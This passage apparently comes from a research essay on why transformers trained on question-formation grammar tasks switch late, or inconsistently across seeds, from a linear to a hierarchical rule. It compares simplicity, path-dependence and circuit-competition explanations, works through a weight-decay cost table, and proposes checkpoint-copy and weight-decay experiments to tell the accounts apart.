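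Their simplified model can show how a network might get stuck. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit therefore needs weights of size P × w^(1/κ) to produce a logit of w, where P is the size it needs for a logit of 1. Suppose that circuit A has P = 3, the less efficient circuit B has P = 4, and together they must produce a logit of 10. The table shows the squared size of all the weights, which weight decay pushes down:

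| Layers | All from B | 9 from B, 1 from A | 5 from each | All from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,305 | 625 | 900 |
| 2 | 160 | 153 | 125 | 90 |
| 3 | 74 | 78 | 73 | 42 |

With one layer, a mixture of A and B has the lowest cost. With two, every shift from B to A lowers the cost. With three, a complete shift to A would lower the cost a lot, but the first small shift raises it from 74 to 78. A network that starts with B would need a random change in its weights to get past this barrier, so some seeds might switch early, some late and some never. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the circuits have separate weights, which may not be true of the two grammatical rules.

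### Applying competition to the grammar tasks

If networks learn the linear rule faster but the hierarchical rule is more efficient, all runs should start with the linear rule and many should switch late. If the two rules are almost equally efficient, different seeds could lead to different rules, and a single run might switch back and forth. The coexisting linear and hierarchical subnetworks are also consistent with this explanation. But no one seems to have measured the efficiency of either rule in these networks.

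The role of weight decay is also uncertain. Qin and colleagues trained with the Adam optimizer and mention no weight decay, yet their networks switched late. In Murty and colleagues' experiments, the weights grew during training instead of shrinking. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary grokking can also occur without weight decay, which makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent alone has a similar effect.

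The argument about data size also does not carry over directly. The linear rule is general, so more sentences of the same kinds need not make it less efficient. More kinds of sentence might, because embedded clauses add to the short word sequences a network has to learn. This would link efficiency to Qin and colleagues' view that different kinds of sentence favour different rules.

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) offer a different theory of the delay in *Grokking as Structural Inference*. In the one-layer transformer they analyse, the layers after attention quickly memorize the answers. The loss then falls close to zero, and attention receives almost no signal about which words matter. The paper proves an upper limit on this signal proportional to the square root of the loss, so a loss 100 times smaller cuts the limit to a tenth, other things being equal. Attention can improve only after weight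 decay erodes the memorized answers.

The linear rule could block learning in a similar way, since it already predicts the first word of every training question. But the proof doesn't cover that case. A language model's loss on the grammar data stays well above zero, because no network can predict the randomly chosen nouns and verbs. Hidajat and colleagues sped up generalization by rewarding attention to the relevant positions. Rewarding attention to the main auxiliary would test whether slow learning in attention causes the delay on questions, although it would also give the network part of the answer.

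### Which results would separate the accounts

| Observation | Simplicity | Path dependence | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks need varied structures to learn a general rule | explains it, if types count more than sentences | no prediction | explains it, if variety makes memorizing costlier |
| All runs start with the linear rule | needs a different measure of simplicity for early training | no prediction | explains it, if the linear rule is faster to learn |
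| Many runs switch late | needs a slow search | needs a later component that displaces the first | explains it, if the hierarchical rule is more efficient |
| Seeds end with different rules | only near a tie | explains it | explains it near a tie |
| Some runs keep swinging | no explanation | conflicts with stable clusters | plausible near a tie |

The competition theory explains the most observations, but it also has the most free parameters. Without independent measurements of learning speeds and efficiencies, a researcher could choose values that fit almost any curve.

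A more direct test would be to save a network when its loss levels off and continue training many copies of it, each with a different order of examples. If early events fix the outcome, all copies of one network should learn the same rule. If every copy has the same chance of learning the hierarchical rule, whichever network it came from, two copies of one network should disagree as often as two unrelated runs. For example, if 75% of all runs learn the hierarchical rule, two copies should disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. If competition between circuits determines the outcome, the rate of disagreement should depend on the saved network. Copies should mostly agree if one circuit is already much stronger than the other, and often disagree if the two are about equally strong. Repeating the test at later checkpoints would show when the outcome becomes fixed.

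Varying the weight decay would help distinguish the simplicity explanation from the competition explanation. It leaves the shortest description of the data unchanged, but according to Varma and colleagues, stronger weight decay should make an efficient circuit take over sooner. The evidence so far doesn't clearly indicate that the hierarchical rule is the efficient one. DuSell and Cotterell found that an optimizer with weight decay generally weakened the preference for the hierarchical rule, and that the effect in the bracket task changed direction with depth.

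Researchers could also take a network that follows the hierarchical rule and continue its training on copies of which only 1% are center-embedded. Networks trained on such data from the start all learn the linear rule. If this network switched to the linear rule, its current data would matter more than its earlier training, as explanations based on simplicity and on efficiency both suggest. If it kept the hierarchical rule however long training continued, two networks could follow different rules on the same data because of what they had learned before.
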